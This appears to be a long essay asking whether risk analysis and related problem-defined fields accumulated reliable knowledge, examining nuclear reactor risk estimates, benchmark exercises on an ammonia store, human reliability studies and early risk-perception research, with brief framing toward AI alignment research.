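# Did risk analysis, bioethics, futures studies and cybersecurity accumulate reliable knowledge, and what does that imply for AI alignment research?

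## What a problem-defined field is, and how to tell whether its knowledge accumulates

A problem-defined field is a research field held together by a practical problem, without a shared theory or method. Other fields form around a theory, as genetics formed around the gene, or around an instrument. A problem-defined field forms because somebody has to make a decision, such as whether a reactor is safe enough to license or when a doctor may switch off a ventilator, and people from several disciplines start working on the answer. Risk analysis, bioethics, futures studies and cybersecurity are examples, and each has had decades to produce results. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend and to check that they do, is a younger one.

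The older fields are useful to AI alignment research mainly if we can tell which of their results were reliable. Knowledge accumulates when later work relies on earlier results and those results hold up under that use. The second condition is needed because researchers can cite a field's founders for fifty years without finding out whether the founders were right.

### The four fields

Risk analysis estimates how likely harms are and how bad they would be. It developed in the 1960s and 1970s through work on missiles, nuclear reactors and industrial chemicals, and much of its early funding came from US agencies that had to build or regulate them. The milestones that McDaniels and Small list in *Risk Analysis and Society* include a method that Bell Labs developed for the US Air Force in 1961 and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's first probabilistic study of reactor safety in 1975.

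Bioethics began in the 1960s. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, traces it to new medical powers such as heart transplants and to scandals such as the Tuskegee experiment, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. Most doctors did not want to spend time on the ethical questions these raised, so theologians and philosophers took them up, with money from the Rockefeller and Kennedy foundations and the National Endowment for the Humanities.

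Futures studies developed after the Second World War, when military planners wanted to anticipate technologies and conflicts for which they had no data. The US Air Force paid for much of the early work through the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and the Ford Foundation supported a French branch. A forecasting offshoot, in which people compete by making scored predictions, got its largest boost from US intelligence funding in 2011.

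Cybersecurity dates from around 1970, when the US Defense Department wanted to run secret and ordinary work on the same computers and needed to know whether one user could read another's files. By 2001 the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, was paying for scholarships and new university courses, according to *Practicing a Science of Security* (Spring, Moore and Pym, 2017).

### Why accumulation is in doubt

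All four fields borrow their methods. McDaniels and Small repeat an older description of risk assessment as a "hybrid discipline", list foundations running from physics and toxicology to law and ethics, and leave open how far risk analysis has become a discipline. Borrowing is easy and often sensible, but a method's success in one field doesn't show that it will work in another. Bell Labs developed the fault tree in 1961 for the launch safety of Minuteman missiles. It breaks an accident down into the component failures that could cause it and combines their probabilities. Its success with missiles doesn't establish that it gives the right probability for a reactor accident.

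These fields must also give advice before they have enough evidence. In *Science and Trans-Science*, the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg (1972) described how engineers, who have a deadline and a budget, make a part stronger than it probably needs to be when they are unsure of a material. This is good practice, but when the structure stands, nobody learns whether the original estimate was right.

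Worst of all, practitioners often cannot observe the outcome they care about. A computer network may go a year without a known break-in because its defences are good, because no attacker was interested, or because nobody noticed the intruder. Spring and colleagues quote a request from the US Defense Department to its scientific advisers, in which the department complained that it was hard to tell whether a change to its systems had made them more or less secure, let alone by how much.

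### Kuhn, Weinberg and Collins

The best-known account of how a science starts to accumulate knowledge is the historian Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Its central term is the paradigm, a concrete achievement impressive enough to draw researchers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. Optics had no paradigm before Newton. Kuhn's chapter *The Route to Normal Science* describes competing schools in which each writer felt obliged to rebuild the subject from its foundations, picked whichever observations suited, and was as concerned with answering the other schools as with explaining nature. Kuhn considered these writers scientists but thought their combined work fell short of science. The study of electricity went through a similar phase until Benjamin Franklin explained the Leyden jar, a device for storing charge. Researchers then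 stopped restating fundamentals and built special equipment to study narrower questions.

Problem-defined fields fit awkwardly into this scheme. Kuhn noted that scientists with a paradigm can choose problems that look solvable, whereas engineers and many doctors have to take urgent ones whether or not they have the tools to solve them. In another chapter, *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, he compares a pressing problem such as curing cancer to a jigsaw with pieces drawn at random from two boxes. There may be no solution, so failure does not show a lack of skill. Kuhn also observed that new journals and learned societies usually mark the arrival of a first paradigm, but he made an exception for medicine, technology and law, which exist to serve an outside need. The existence of journals on risk or bioethics is therefore weak evidence that the field has a paradigm, and the same caution applies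 in the current argument over whether alignment research lacks one.

Kuhn did not make consensus the test of knowledge, though readers sometimes think he did. He thought that progress looks obvious in a mature science partly because no rival school disputes it, and that the winners of a scientific revolution will always describe the result as progress. Later historians have softened his account further. Rudwick, in *Constructive Controversy and the Growth of Knowledge*, finds ordinary science livelier than Kuhn allowed, and prefers the modest sense of "paradigm", a piece of research that others can use as a model. That sense suits problem-defined fields better, because a field with no grand theory can still have a few results worth copying.

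Weinberg had a different worry, which would remain even if everyone in the field agreed. Some questions of fact can be stated in scientific terms but cannot be answered by science. Weinberg called these trans-scientific, and his main example was low-level radiation. In mice, a dose of 30 roentgens of X-rays doubles the natural mutation rate. If the effect is proportional to dose, then 150 millirems, close to the yearly limit that standard-setting bodies accepted at the time, should raise the rate by half a per cent. Detecting so small a rise directly, at 95 per cent confidence, would take about 8 billion mice. The sample needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the effect, so raising the dose thirtyfold cuts it nearly a thousandfold, to about 10 million mice, which is still too many for a practical experiment.

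Reactor accidents pose the same difficulty. Weinberg gave a typical calculated probability of a catastrophe as one in ten million per reactor per year, and said that checking it directly would mean something like running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. The estimate implies an average of one catastrophe in those ten million reactor-years, but even if it were exactly right, there would be a 37 per cent chance of seeing none. And no one can prove that the analysts have thought of every way a reactor can fail.

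Weinberg extended the term to the behaviour of particular individuals, which varies too much for precise prediction, and to questions of value, such as which science deserves funding. A letter to the journal that had published his article, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that this mixed up questions science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. The objection is a good one, because the second group can shrink. In an example Weinberg gave himself, engineers learned to build reactors that emitted a hundredth or less of what the original standards allowed, which made the dispute about low doses much less heated without any more experiments on mice. For the questions that remain, Weinberg thought scientists' crucial duty was to say where the science stops, which neither side in the radiation debate had been willing to do.

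In 1994 the sociologist Randall Collins asked why the natural sciences reach agreement so quickly, and he credited their equipment. Researchers inherit instruments, modify them, and use them to produce new phenomena. Because new discoveries are always within reach, making the next one brings more prestige than disputing the last, so old disputes lapse. Careful observation alone cannot explain this fast pattern, since people observed carefully long before it began in the seventeenth century. On his account, the main obstacle for the social sciences is a lack of instruments that dependably produce new phenomena, rather than ideology, bad philosophy or too little data. The argument explains speed and agreement better than it explains truth. Still, a false result has a fair chance of being exposed when somebody builds the next instrument on it, and a field without such a chain of instruments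 lacks that check.

### Is physics the wrong yardstick?

Defenders of problem-defined fields can fairly object that all this judges those fields by the standards of physics. Funtowicz and Ravetz (1993), in *Science for the Post-Normal Age*, argue that Kuhn's normal science is a poor model where "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". For such cases they propose an "extended peer community", in which everyone with a stake in the issue helps judge the quality of the science. Spring and colleagues defend cybersecurity on other grounds. They argue that critics who fault it for lacking laws of nature and proper experiments assume a picture of science that philosophers had largely abandoned by 1970. It is contested whether even biology has laws.

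The comparison also makes the established disciplines look better at accumulating knowledge than they are. Elman, Gerring and Mahoney find in *The Production of Knowledge* that much of social science still seems unable to accumulate knowledge, and *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) describes how doubts about replication have grown into doubts about the whole practice of building on published results.

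Most of this is right, but if a regulator licenses a plant because of a wrong failure rate, the danger is the same whichever philosophy of science is correct. Funtowicz and Ravetz largely accept the point. They complain that, despite all the work on computer models of risk and the environment, there had been little attempt to check whether the models helped either knowledge or policy, and they call for urgent quality assurance. Their extended peer community could help with part of this by saying whose losses matter and supplying facts the experts missed, but it could not determine whether a failure rate is wrong by a factor of ten. A fairer standard than physics, lower but still hard to meet, would be whether decision-makers did better with the field's advice than they would have done without it.

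### Growth, influence, agreement and reliable knowledge

People who praise a field often fail to distinguish its growth, its influence on practice, the agreement among its members, and the reliable knowledge it has produced.

Growth is the easiest to produce with money. Muehlhauser concludes that the obvious ways of building a field, such as paying for workshops, fellowships and professorships, often work. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics, founded in 1971, had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. But growth can also hinder accumulation. In *Social Sciences as Learning Systems*, Smelser (2001) argues that as the social sciences expanded, they split into ever smaller specialities, dispersing knowledge more than unifying it.

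Bioethics gained influence nearly as fast. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics; by 1984, 84 per cent of schools did. In a 1983 survey, 4.3 per cent of hospitals had an ethics committee; two years later, 60 per cent did. These adoption figures don't measure whether the committees helped, but the history from which Muehlhauser takes them also reports evidence that the committees eased the moral distress caused by chaotic decision-making.

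Agreement is the easiest thing to mistake for knowledge, so we need to distinguish reliability from validity. Reliability is agreement between independent people or teams who apply the same method to the same case. Validity is agreement between a method's results and what is true or what happens. Suppose a mountain region hires inspectors to score 200 slopes for avalanche danger. Training courses and a journal follow, and insurers start to demand the score. Any two inspectors score the same slope within a couple of points of each other, because they use the same checklist. After ten winters, 3 of the 20 slopes with high scores have had an avalanche, as have 27 of the 180 with low scores. That is 15 per cent in both groups, so the score is highly reliable but useless for predicting avalanches.

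If two teams get incompatible answers, at least one of them is wrong, so low reliability alone counts against a method. High reliability shows only that the method is worth checking against the world. Knowledge deserves to be called reliable when the method behind it gives consistent answers across teams and those answers have held up when checked against the world.

### Five questions for every case

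1. Did the method face an outside test? An outside test is a check whose answer does not depend on the judgement of the people who use the method. Counting avalanches is one. Asking senior inspectors whether the scores look sensible is not.
2. Do independent teams get the same answer? The best evidence comes from a benchmark exercise, in which several teams analyse the same case separately and somebody compares their answers.
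3. Does later work depend on earlier results? Citation is not enough. The later work should be of a kind that would go wrong if the earlier result were false.
4. Was anything dropped because evidence went against it? A negative result is a finding that a method or intervention does not do what people expected of it, and it ought to cost the method some users. If a field has never given anything up, its members were either very lucky or not looking.
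5. How did the method become standard? A standard method is one that practitioners are expected or legally required to use, whether or not anyone has shown that it works. Good evidence can put a method in that position. So can a court ruling, a funder's requirements, the only textbook on the market, or fashion, a rise and fall in popularity that evidence about performance does not explain and that sociologists have their own theories about.

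## Risk analysis: estimating how often nuclear and chemical plants fail

Probabilistic risk assessment is the standard way to estimate how often a reactor or chemical plant will have a serious accident. It is a good first case because its results are numbers, so two teams can compare their estimates for the same plant, and anyone can compare those estimates with the accident record.

The estimated failure rates have not done well in either comparison. The method has a better record of finding a plant's weak points, and much of the argument about it is over whether that is enough.

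### How the calculation works

Almost no reactor has ever melted down, so analysts cannot estimate a particular plant's meltdown rate by counting past meltdowns there. Instead, they break the accident into smaller failures that are common enough to count and combine the rates of those failures. Here is a simplified example for an imaginary reactor.

1. The analyst picks an initiating event, which is something that could start an accident, and estimates how often it happens. Suppose the pumps that supply normal cooling water stop once every 100 years.
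2. An event tree sets out what could happen next. At each fork a safety measure works or fails. In this reactor a backup cooling system should start by itself. If it doesn't, the operators can still cool the core by hand. The core melts only if both measures fail.
3. A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes. Here the backup system fails if its power supply fails, or if both of its pumps fail.
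4. Failure data supply the probabilities. Say that at similar plants the power supply fails 1 time in 1,000 when needed, and each pump 1 time in 50. If the pumps fail independently, both fail together 1 time in 2,500. The backup system then fails with a probability of about 0.001 + 0.0004 = 0.0014.
5. Human reliability analysis supplies the chance of operator error. The analyst judges that a crew would fail to cool the core by hand 1 time in 10.

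Multiplying 0.01 × 0.0014 × 0.1 gives 0.0000014 a year, or about one core melt from this cause in 700,000 reactor-years. (A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year.) In a real assessment, analysts repeat this for many sequences and add up the results to get the plant's core damage frequency.

The pump figures are reliable because pumps fail often enough for people to have counted the failures. The figure for the crew is largely judgement, and if the true value is 1 in 2, the final answer is five times too low. Assuming that failures are independent can cause a far larger error. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) gives an extreme example from Fukushima, which had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, twelve would fail together about once in 100 billion years. The 2011 tsunami knocked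 out twelve at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Analysts can add common causes to a fault tree, but only the ones they have thought of.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Early estimates of reactor accident rates were too far apart to be useful. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, published a study in 1957 with a worst case of 3,400 deaths. The study took its probability, about one in a million per reactor-year, from a poll of experts. When the commission tried to update the study in the mid-1960s, one contractor estimated from the short operating record that a major accident would happen at most once in 500 reactor-years. A second attempt, which combined judgement with failure data, produced figures between one in 100 million and one in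 10 million billion. The commission's staff considered both estimates useless, and the commission did not publish the update.

Manufacturers' estimates were no better. General Electric put the odds of a reactor failing to shut down when it should at less than one in 400 trillion. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

In 1972 the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to do the job properly. Saul Levine, of the commission's staff, ran the project from day to day. It employed nearly 60 experts, and its report became known as WASH-1400. The commission's leaders wanted a result that would bury the 1957 study and reassure the public, and one commissioner added a section comparing reactors with cars, aeroplanes and lifts. (Why such comparisons failed to reassure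 people became a research subject of its own.) In May 1973 Rasmussen gave them roughly what they hoped for, a one-in-a-million chance of a core melt with serious effects on health. Wellock describes this figure as more judgement than method, because the team had built few fault trees by then.

When the team did build them, the estimated chance of a core melt rose. The draft of August 1974 put it at one in 17,000 per reactor-year, nearly sixty times the traditional figure of one in a million. The final figure, in 1975, was about one in 20,000. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe or of the reactor vessel, but Rasmussen's team found that small leaks, human error and common-cause failures mattered more. One of the better arguments for the method is that its result contradicted the answer that the sponsors wanted and the project's leader expected.

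The report was still very badly received. Critics attacked its data, its arithmetic and its summary, which compared very uncertain reactor risks with well-measured ones such as air crashes. In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over as regulator, appointed a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis. According to NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short official history, the committee's 1978 report praised the methodology but called some calculations "indefensible" and faulted the summary for using "soothing tones" despite the uncertainty. Early in 1979 the NRC disowned the summary and said it did not regard the study's numerical estimates of overall accident risk as reliable. One official remembered that this had a chilling effect on the staff.

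About two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open, water drained out of the cooling system, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water supply. WASH-1400 had drawn attention to this kind of accident, a small leak made worse by human error. The official inquiries called for more risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman was describing it as important for licensing, new designs and deciding what to inspect.

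Three Mile Island was a limited outside test. We cannot determine from a single accident whether the true rate is one in 20,000 or one in 2,000. But the accident is some evidence about the ranking of causes, because the older approach had directed regulators' attention to other causes.

Later work built directly on the study, and probabilistic risk assessment became a standard method. Analysts still join event trees and fault trees into one calculation, which was the study's main technical novelty. In the 1990s American utilities assessed their plants one by one, and they later updated the results when they applied to renew licences. The NRC set a goal of less than one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, as calculated by these assessments, and other countries adopted similar limits. Two American engineering societies wrote a standard for the assessments, and other specialists review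 each utility's work against it, as Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues describe in *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?* (2026). Such reviews can catch mistakes and omissions, but they don't test the work independently, because the reviewers rely on the same kind of judgement as the analysts.

### The 1975 estimate against the accident record

Nobody could check Weinberg's figure for a reactor catastrophe. The 1975 figure for core melts is easier to check, because the world's reactors have now run long enough to allow a rough comparison.

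By the end of 2012, reactors had accumulated 15,247 reactor-years of operation. At the 1975 rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, we should expect about 0.76 core melts in that time. Raju, who leaves out experimental reactors and includes only accidents in which a significant amount of fuel melted, counts eight damaged reactors: two at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), one each at Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986) and Greifswald in East Germany (1989), and three at Fukushima (2011). Eight core melts is one per 1,900 reactor-years, about ten times the 1975 rate. If core melts happened independently at the 1975 rate, the chance of eight or more would be about 1 in 700,000.

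There are good objections to this comparison. One tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so they are hardly independent. Raju counts them separately because each reactor also contributes its own years of operation, but he also gives figures that count them as one accident. The comparison also mixes reactor designs. WASH-1400 covered American light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant, whereas the Saint-Laurent reactors were gas-cooled and Chernobyl's was a Soviet graphite design. Some of the accidents happened early in the industry's history or soon after a reactor started up, and operators have learned from them. The 1975 figure came almost entirely from failures that begin inside the plant, so a tsunami was outside its scope.

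The table shows how much these choices matter. Each row uses the same expected number, 0.76.

| Accidents counted | Number | Chance of at least this many at the 1975 rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every damaged reactor on Raju's list | 8 | 1 in 700,000 |
| Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 1 in 7,000 |
| Light-water reactors only, Fukushima as one | 3 | 1 in 24 |
| Light-water reactors only, without Fukushima | 2 | 1 in 6 |

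The last two rows make the estimate look better than it should, because light-water reactors account for only part of the 15,247 reactor-years, so the expected number should be lower. Even so, the record does not clearly refute the 1975 figure as an estimate of what Rasmussen's team modelled. But the figure was far too low as an estimate of how often the world's reactors melt, which is what people who live near a plant care about. It is also uncomfortable that each exclusion, however reasonable, became attractive only after an accident.

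Raju was disputing the much lower figures that manufacturers quote for new designs. Westinghouse calculated about five core-damage accidents per ten million reactor-years for its AP1000, and Areva about seven for its EPR. Raju argues that the record almost certainly rules out rates this low for the existing fleet, even if safety has improved exponentially over time. This is weaker evidence about the new designs, because no AP1000 or EPR was running during the period he covers. Even so, Westinghouse is claiming a rate about a thousand times lower than the observed one, and most of the support for that claim comes from the same kind of calculation.

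Defenders of the method also argue that its value lies in ranking a plant's weaknesses. In NRC's account of the method's revival after 1979, analysts could concentrate on making reactors safer once they no longer had to prove that reactors were the safest of all technologies.

The imaginary reactor shows why this is plausible. Its power supply accounts for 0.001 of the backup system's 0.0014 failure probability, so a second power supply would be a better purchase than a third pump. That advice stays the same if the initiating event is ten times as common as the analyst thought, or if the crew fails half the time. But if each pump fails 1 time in 10 instead of 1 in 50, both pumps fail together 1 time in 100, and the third pump becomes the better purchase. So a ranking stays the same when an error scales everything equally, but it may change when the error is in one component. The ranking also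 leaves out any hazard that nobody included in the analysis.

### Seven teams and one ammonia store

If the defence is right, independent teams should at least agree on the ranking. European researchers have twice asked several teams to separately analyse an ammonia store. Eleven teams took part in the first benchmark exercise, from 1988 to 1990, and seven in the second, ASSURANCE, from 1998 to 2001.

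*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports the second exercise. The seven teams were professional risk analysts from consultancies, research institutes, a university and the British safety regulator. The plant had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes of ammonia, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and loading and unloading areas for ships and trucks. All the teams received the same documents, could join one site visit and saw the answers to each other's questions. Each team looked for hazards in its own way, then all analysed the same eleven accident scenarios. Six teams calculated probabilities. The seventh used a deterministic method, counting how many independent things must go wrong before the accident happens.

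The first results differed widely, in some cases by a factor of 10,000, partly because the teams had made different assumptions. Their estimates of the length of one pipe ranged from 10 to 1,000 metres. Only some teams accounted for certain pipes being in use part of the time, and only some included valves. Teams also used different handbooks of failure rates, and sometimes took different numbers from the same handbook. The organisers accepted part of the blame, because their descriptions of the scenarios were ambiguous and the teams had little contact with the plant's staff. They then specified the pipe lengths, operating hours and numbers of deliveries, and asked for new calculations.

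Most of the gaps shrank, but estimates of how often the connection between a truck and its unloading arm would break still differed widely. The lowest was 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, or once in nearly 7 million years, and the highest was 2.1 × 10⁻³, or once in about 480 years. The highest was 14,000 times the lowest, even though the professionals had agreed on how many trucks arrived each year.

One team accounted for most of the spread in the estimates. It had split the event into four possible causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves off by accident, a flange is defective, or somebody connects the flanges badly. Handbooks had data only for the first, so the team guessed the other three, and these guesses made up most of its total. Without this team, the estimates differ by a factor of about 40.

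Lauridsen and colleagues call the outlier exceptionally pessimistic, but it may be closer to the truth than the estimates from teams that relied on a general handbook figure. The team behind it guessed at a real cause, since trucks do sometimes move off while still connected. A benchmark exercise cannot settle which estimate is closest, because it measures reliability and nobody knows the true rate. Estimates for other failures also differed widely. Lauridsen and colleagues describe these gaps as basically 10- to 100-fold after the recalculation, yet their own summary has ratios of 248 for the rupture of a ship's tank, 615 for the ship's unloading connection and 3,133 for the rupture of a truck's tank.

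The ranking was much more consistent. In the first round, all six probabilistic teams put the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely events, and four put the failure of the ship's unloading connection among the most likely. In the recalculated figures, all six ranked the failure of the ship's connection most likely. Agreement about the truck's tank weakened a little. Four teams still ranked its rupture least likely, but one ranked it fourth most likely of the eleven events.

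This agreement gives the defence real support, but teams that draw on overlapping handbooks will tend to agree whether or not the handbooks are right. The deterministic team, which did not use failure rates, ranked the events in almost the reverse order, with failure of the truck's tank among the most likely and failure of the ship's connection among the least. Lauridsen and colleagues reasonably object that counting barriers is no use unless you also ask how strong each one is, but the teams that agreed still shared a method.

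A risk assessment must estimate how far the gas would spread as well as how often accidents would happen. For the rupture of a pressurised tank in calm weather, the teams' estimates of the distance at which people would start to die ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. For a ship's tank, they ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. Part of the range for the ship's tank came from gaps in scientific knowledge, since the teams' estimates of how much ammonia evaporates when spilled on water ran from 8 to 60 per cent. The teams also interpreted terms differently. For the refrigerated tank, some took "catastrophic rupture" to mean that the whole tank vanishes and its contents escape at once. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one assumed that 40 per cent of the roof would break.

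For somebody deciding where to allow houses, the combined results were less alarming than the separate estimates behind them. Five teams produced comparable maps of the area where a resident's yearly risk of death exceeds one in a million. The average radius of that area ranged from 820 to 1,676 metres, about a factor of two. For a yearly risk of one in 100,000, however, the radius ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres. Given the dense population that the organisers had invented for the plant, all the probabilistic teams agreed that it broke the Dutch limit on accidents with many victims.

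The most useful lesson is that risk estimates depend on who makes them. An earlier European exercise on the reliability of safety systems had found that the margin of error each team gave for its own answer was much narrower than the spread between teams. Lauridsen and colleagues discuss this as "operational" uncertainty, meaning all the uncertainty that comes from the analyst's choices of database, model, definition and stopping point. No single team can see this uncertainty in its own work. They advise analysts to write down every assumption where the authorities can check it, and to define the worst scenarios very precisely.

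### Predicting what reactor crews will do

The ammonia exercise tested whether teams agree. For one part of the method, human reliability analysis, researchers have also compared predictions with what happened. Analysts estimate the probability that operators will get an emergency task wrong. In the older methods, they typically start from a basic error rate and adjust it for factors such as stress, time pressure and training. In some newer ones, they first write out scenarios in which a crew goes wrong and then judge how likely they are.

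NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) reports the largest test of human reliability analysis (HRA). Fourteen licensed crews faced emergencies in a full-scale control room simulator at Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts, using a range of methods, had predicted how likely the crews were to fail at particular tasks. The people who compared the predictions with the results finished reviewing the predictions before they saw how the crews had performed.

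The crews faced two kinds of emergency, each in an easy and a hard version. In one, a tube broke in a steam generator, and the crew had to work out which generator was leaking and isolate it. In the hard version, the radiation readings that normally reveal the leak also failed, and seven of the fourteen crews failed the task. One team of analysts had estimated the chance of failure at 2 per cent. Every crew failed another task, for which one prediction had put the chance of failure at 2.5 per cent.

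The crews kept interpreting readings and making decisions while they worked through the steps of the emergency procedure, and in the hard scenarios this was where they had trouble. Both teams had wrongly assumed that a crew has nothing left to diagnose once it opens the right procedure.

Even after the NRC set aside the highest and lowest prediction for each task, the remaining predictions differed by up to a factor of 100 in the tube-rupture scenarios and by a factor of about 10 in the others. No method was consistently cautious or optimistic. This matters because regulators often use certain simple methods for screening, assuming they err on the safe side.

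Analysts could also be too pessimistic. In the second emergency, the reactor loses its normal water supply, and the crew must start emergency cooling before the steam generators boil dry. In the hard version, where faulty gauges hid the falling water level, seven of the ten crews whose runs counted missed that deadline. Most analysts assumed that a crew that had missed it would probably also fail to start the cooling in time to prevent core damage, but all seven succeeded.

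Taken together, the predictions ranked the hardest tube-rupture tasks by difficulty reasonably well. But many individual teams got the order wrong or gave nearly the same figure to easy and hard tasks. This matters a lot for the claim that risk assessment is mainly a tool for ranking.

The fourteen crews brought to Norway were too few to estimate a small probability precisely. If none of them failed a task, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 10,000 to 13 per cent. The study therefore tested the methods well on hard tasks but poorly on easy ones, which crews rarely fail. The crews were also working in an unfamiliar control room, and the analysts could not interview them. Few methods were used by more than one team of analysts, so it was often difficult to separate the effect of a method from that of the people using it, as Liao notes in *Assessment of HRA method predictions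 against operating crew performance*.

A follow-up in the United States, *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016), addressed this last problem. Nine teams applied four methods, with at least two teams on each. The teams visited the plant and interviewed its training staff, and four of the plant's crews then ran the scenarios. The predictions improved. For most tasks, all nine teams were within a factor of 10 to 30 of each other, and teams that shared a method were generally within a factor of 10. Most teams also ranked the tasks in roughly the right order. Forester and colleagues suggest that the plant visits may have helped, as may the experience of analysts who had taken part in the first study.

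Some predictions were still badly wrong. All four crews failed the hardest task, and the users of three of the four methods had underestimated its difficulty. For the easiest task, the predictions differed by a factor of about 1,000.

Even when two teams reached similar totals, they sometimes had different reasons. One thought the crew would misunderstand the situation, while the other thought it would understand but make mistakes with the controls. Forester and colleagues conclude that some of the figures may have matched by luck. An analyst who gets the total right for the wrong reason will recommend the wrong repair, such as simpler controls when the crew needs better gauges to understand the situation.

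In response to the results, the NRC began revising one of the simple methods it uses in its own decisions. It also worked with the American electricity industry's research institute on a new method meant to combine the strengths of the old ones. A field ought to treat a negative result this way, but the new method needs the same kind of test before anyone can call it an improvement.

### How far the field has checked itself

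Studies like these are rare. In their 2017 literature review, *Validity and Validation of Safety-Related Quantitative Risk Analysis*, Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers noted that there was much less academic research on whether quantitative risk analyses are valid than their wide use in industry would suggest.

In *Is Risk Analysis Scientific?* (2014), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson and the risk analyst Terje Aven argue that risk analysis is a science. They judge a field by its subject matter, by whether it produces the best available knowledge on that subject, and by the norms its researchers follow. The science, as they define it, includes both knowledge about particular hazards and general work on how to assess and manage risk, but not the final decision, which also depends on values.

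This is a sensible answer to people who dismiss the field for not being physics, but it doesn't do much to show that the numbers are accurate. "Best available" only means better than the alternatives, and the best available estimate for a truck connection can still be wrong by a factor of 100.

A conference paper from July 2026 shows that estimates of accident frequency can depend heavily on who does the analysis. Narukawa and colleagues compared the core damage frequencies that utilities report for 11 Japanese reactors with those for 26 American reactors of the same generation and broadly similar design. They left out earthquakes, tsunamis and, where they could, flooding inside the plant. The Japanese average was 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, or one accident in about 400,000 reactor-years. The American average was 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, or one in about 42,000. By these estimates, some of these decades-old Japanese plants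 are as safe as the newest American designs.

Narukawa and colleagues found that differences between the plants did not explain enough of the gap between the Japanese and American figures. Japan added emergency equipment after Fukushima, but an earlier assessment estimated that the main addition only halved the figure. Automatic switching of the emergency water supply explains why some Japanese plants have lower figures than others, but some American plants have it too. The American assessments are mostly older, yet the figures show no clear trend with age. Japanese analysts do use lower failure rates for several important components, some about ten times lower. Narukawa and colleagues did not rerun the calculations with American data, so they cannot say how much of the gap this explains. They conclude that the figures reflect data and modelling choices as well as equipment, and should not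 be read as direct measures of safety.

They also compared the figures with older ones. Many Japanese estimates are now higher than they were in 2004, before the Fukushima accident, while American estimates have tended to fall since the 1990s. The authors take this as a sign that the earlier Japanese assessments may have lacked sufficiently defensible data and assumptions, and they cite another specialist's phrase for the attitude behind them, a "10⁻⁶ culture". They worry that if an assessment understates the risk, a utility can use the low figure to show that it already meets the safety goal, and then has no reason to look for the weak points that the method is supposed to be good at finding.

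## Risk analysis: why people fear some hazards more than others

The Reactor Safety Study compared reactors with cars and aeroplanes in 1975, but the idea was already old. Ten years earlier, Sowby had compared smoking with living near a nuclear power station and concluded that smoking was much more dangerous per unit of time. Sjöberg (2002), in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, recounts that such comparisons fell into disrepute, presumably because they did not persuade people who already had their own view of the risks.

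Researchers tried to explain those views in two ways. Some studied the risks that people already ran and derived neat formulas, which reanalysis of the data did not support. Others asked people directly and got one of the more repeatable findings in risk research, though it explains differences between hazards better than differences between people.

### Starr's formulas

In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr assumed that society had found acceptable balances of benefit and risk "by trial, error and subsequent corrective steps". If so, it should be possible to infer from accident records how much risk the public will accept from a new technology. He plotted the risk of death from various activities against their benefit in dollars and drew three conclusions. People accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from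 involuntary ones. Acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit can be eight times as dangerous. And people seem to use the death rate from disease as a yardstick for other risks.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to Starr's data and got different results. Part of the evidence for the cube law was that miners in more dangerous jobs earned more. But wages also pay for the work itself, and once Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for that, the remaining pay rose roughly in proportion to the risk. For voluntary activities, the best exponent was 1.8, not 3. For involuntary ones it was about 6, but that came from only three points. They left out the fourth, natural hazards, because Starr had no benefit figure for it and had placed it arbitrarily. The new curves for voluntary and involuntary risks crossed, so the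 ratio between them was not a fixed 1,000.

Starr's data points were questionable. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American by estimating how much the economy would shrink without it, whereas Otway and Cohen used the industry's share of national output and got about $100. Starr also counted driving and flying as involuntary, which is debatable.

Otway and Cohen added that Starr had hedged his results properly and that other people had turned them into "quasi-laws". They also objected, more basically, that accident records show the risks people ran but not what they believed those risks to be. Sjöberg calls Starr's article a "good bad" paper, because its obvious faults stimulated others to improve on it.

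### Asking people directly

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues published *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, a study in which 76 people judged 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. The participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organisation, and their husbands. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study online for *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016), keeping the instructions as close to the original as they could.

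Some participants ranked the 30 hazards by the risk of dying, and the rest ranked them by benefit to society. They gave the lowest item a 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a 20 meant twice the risk or benefit of the lowest item. Then everyone said whether each hazard's present risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it should be or how many times riskier it could be.

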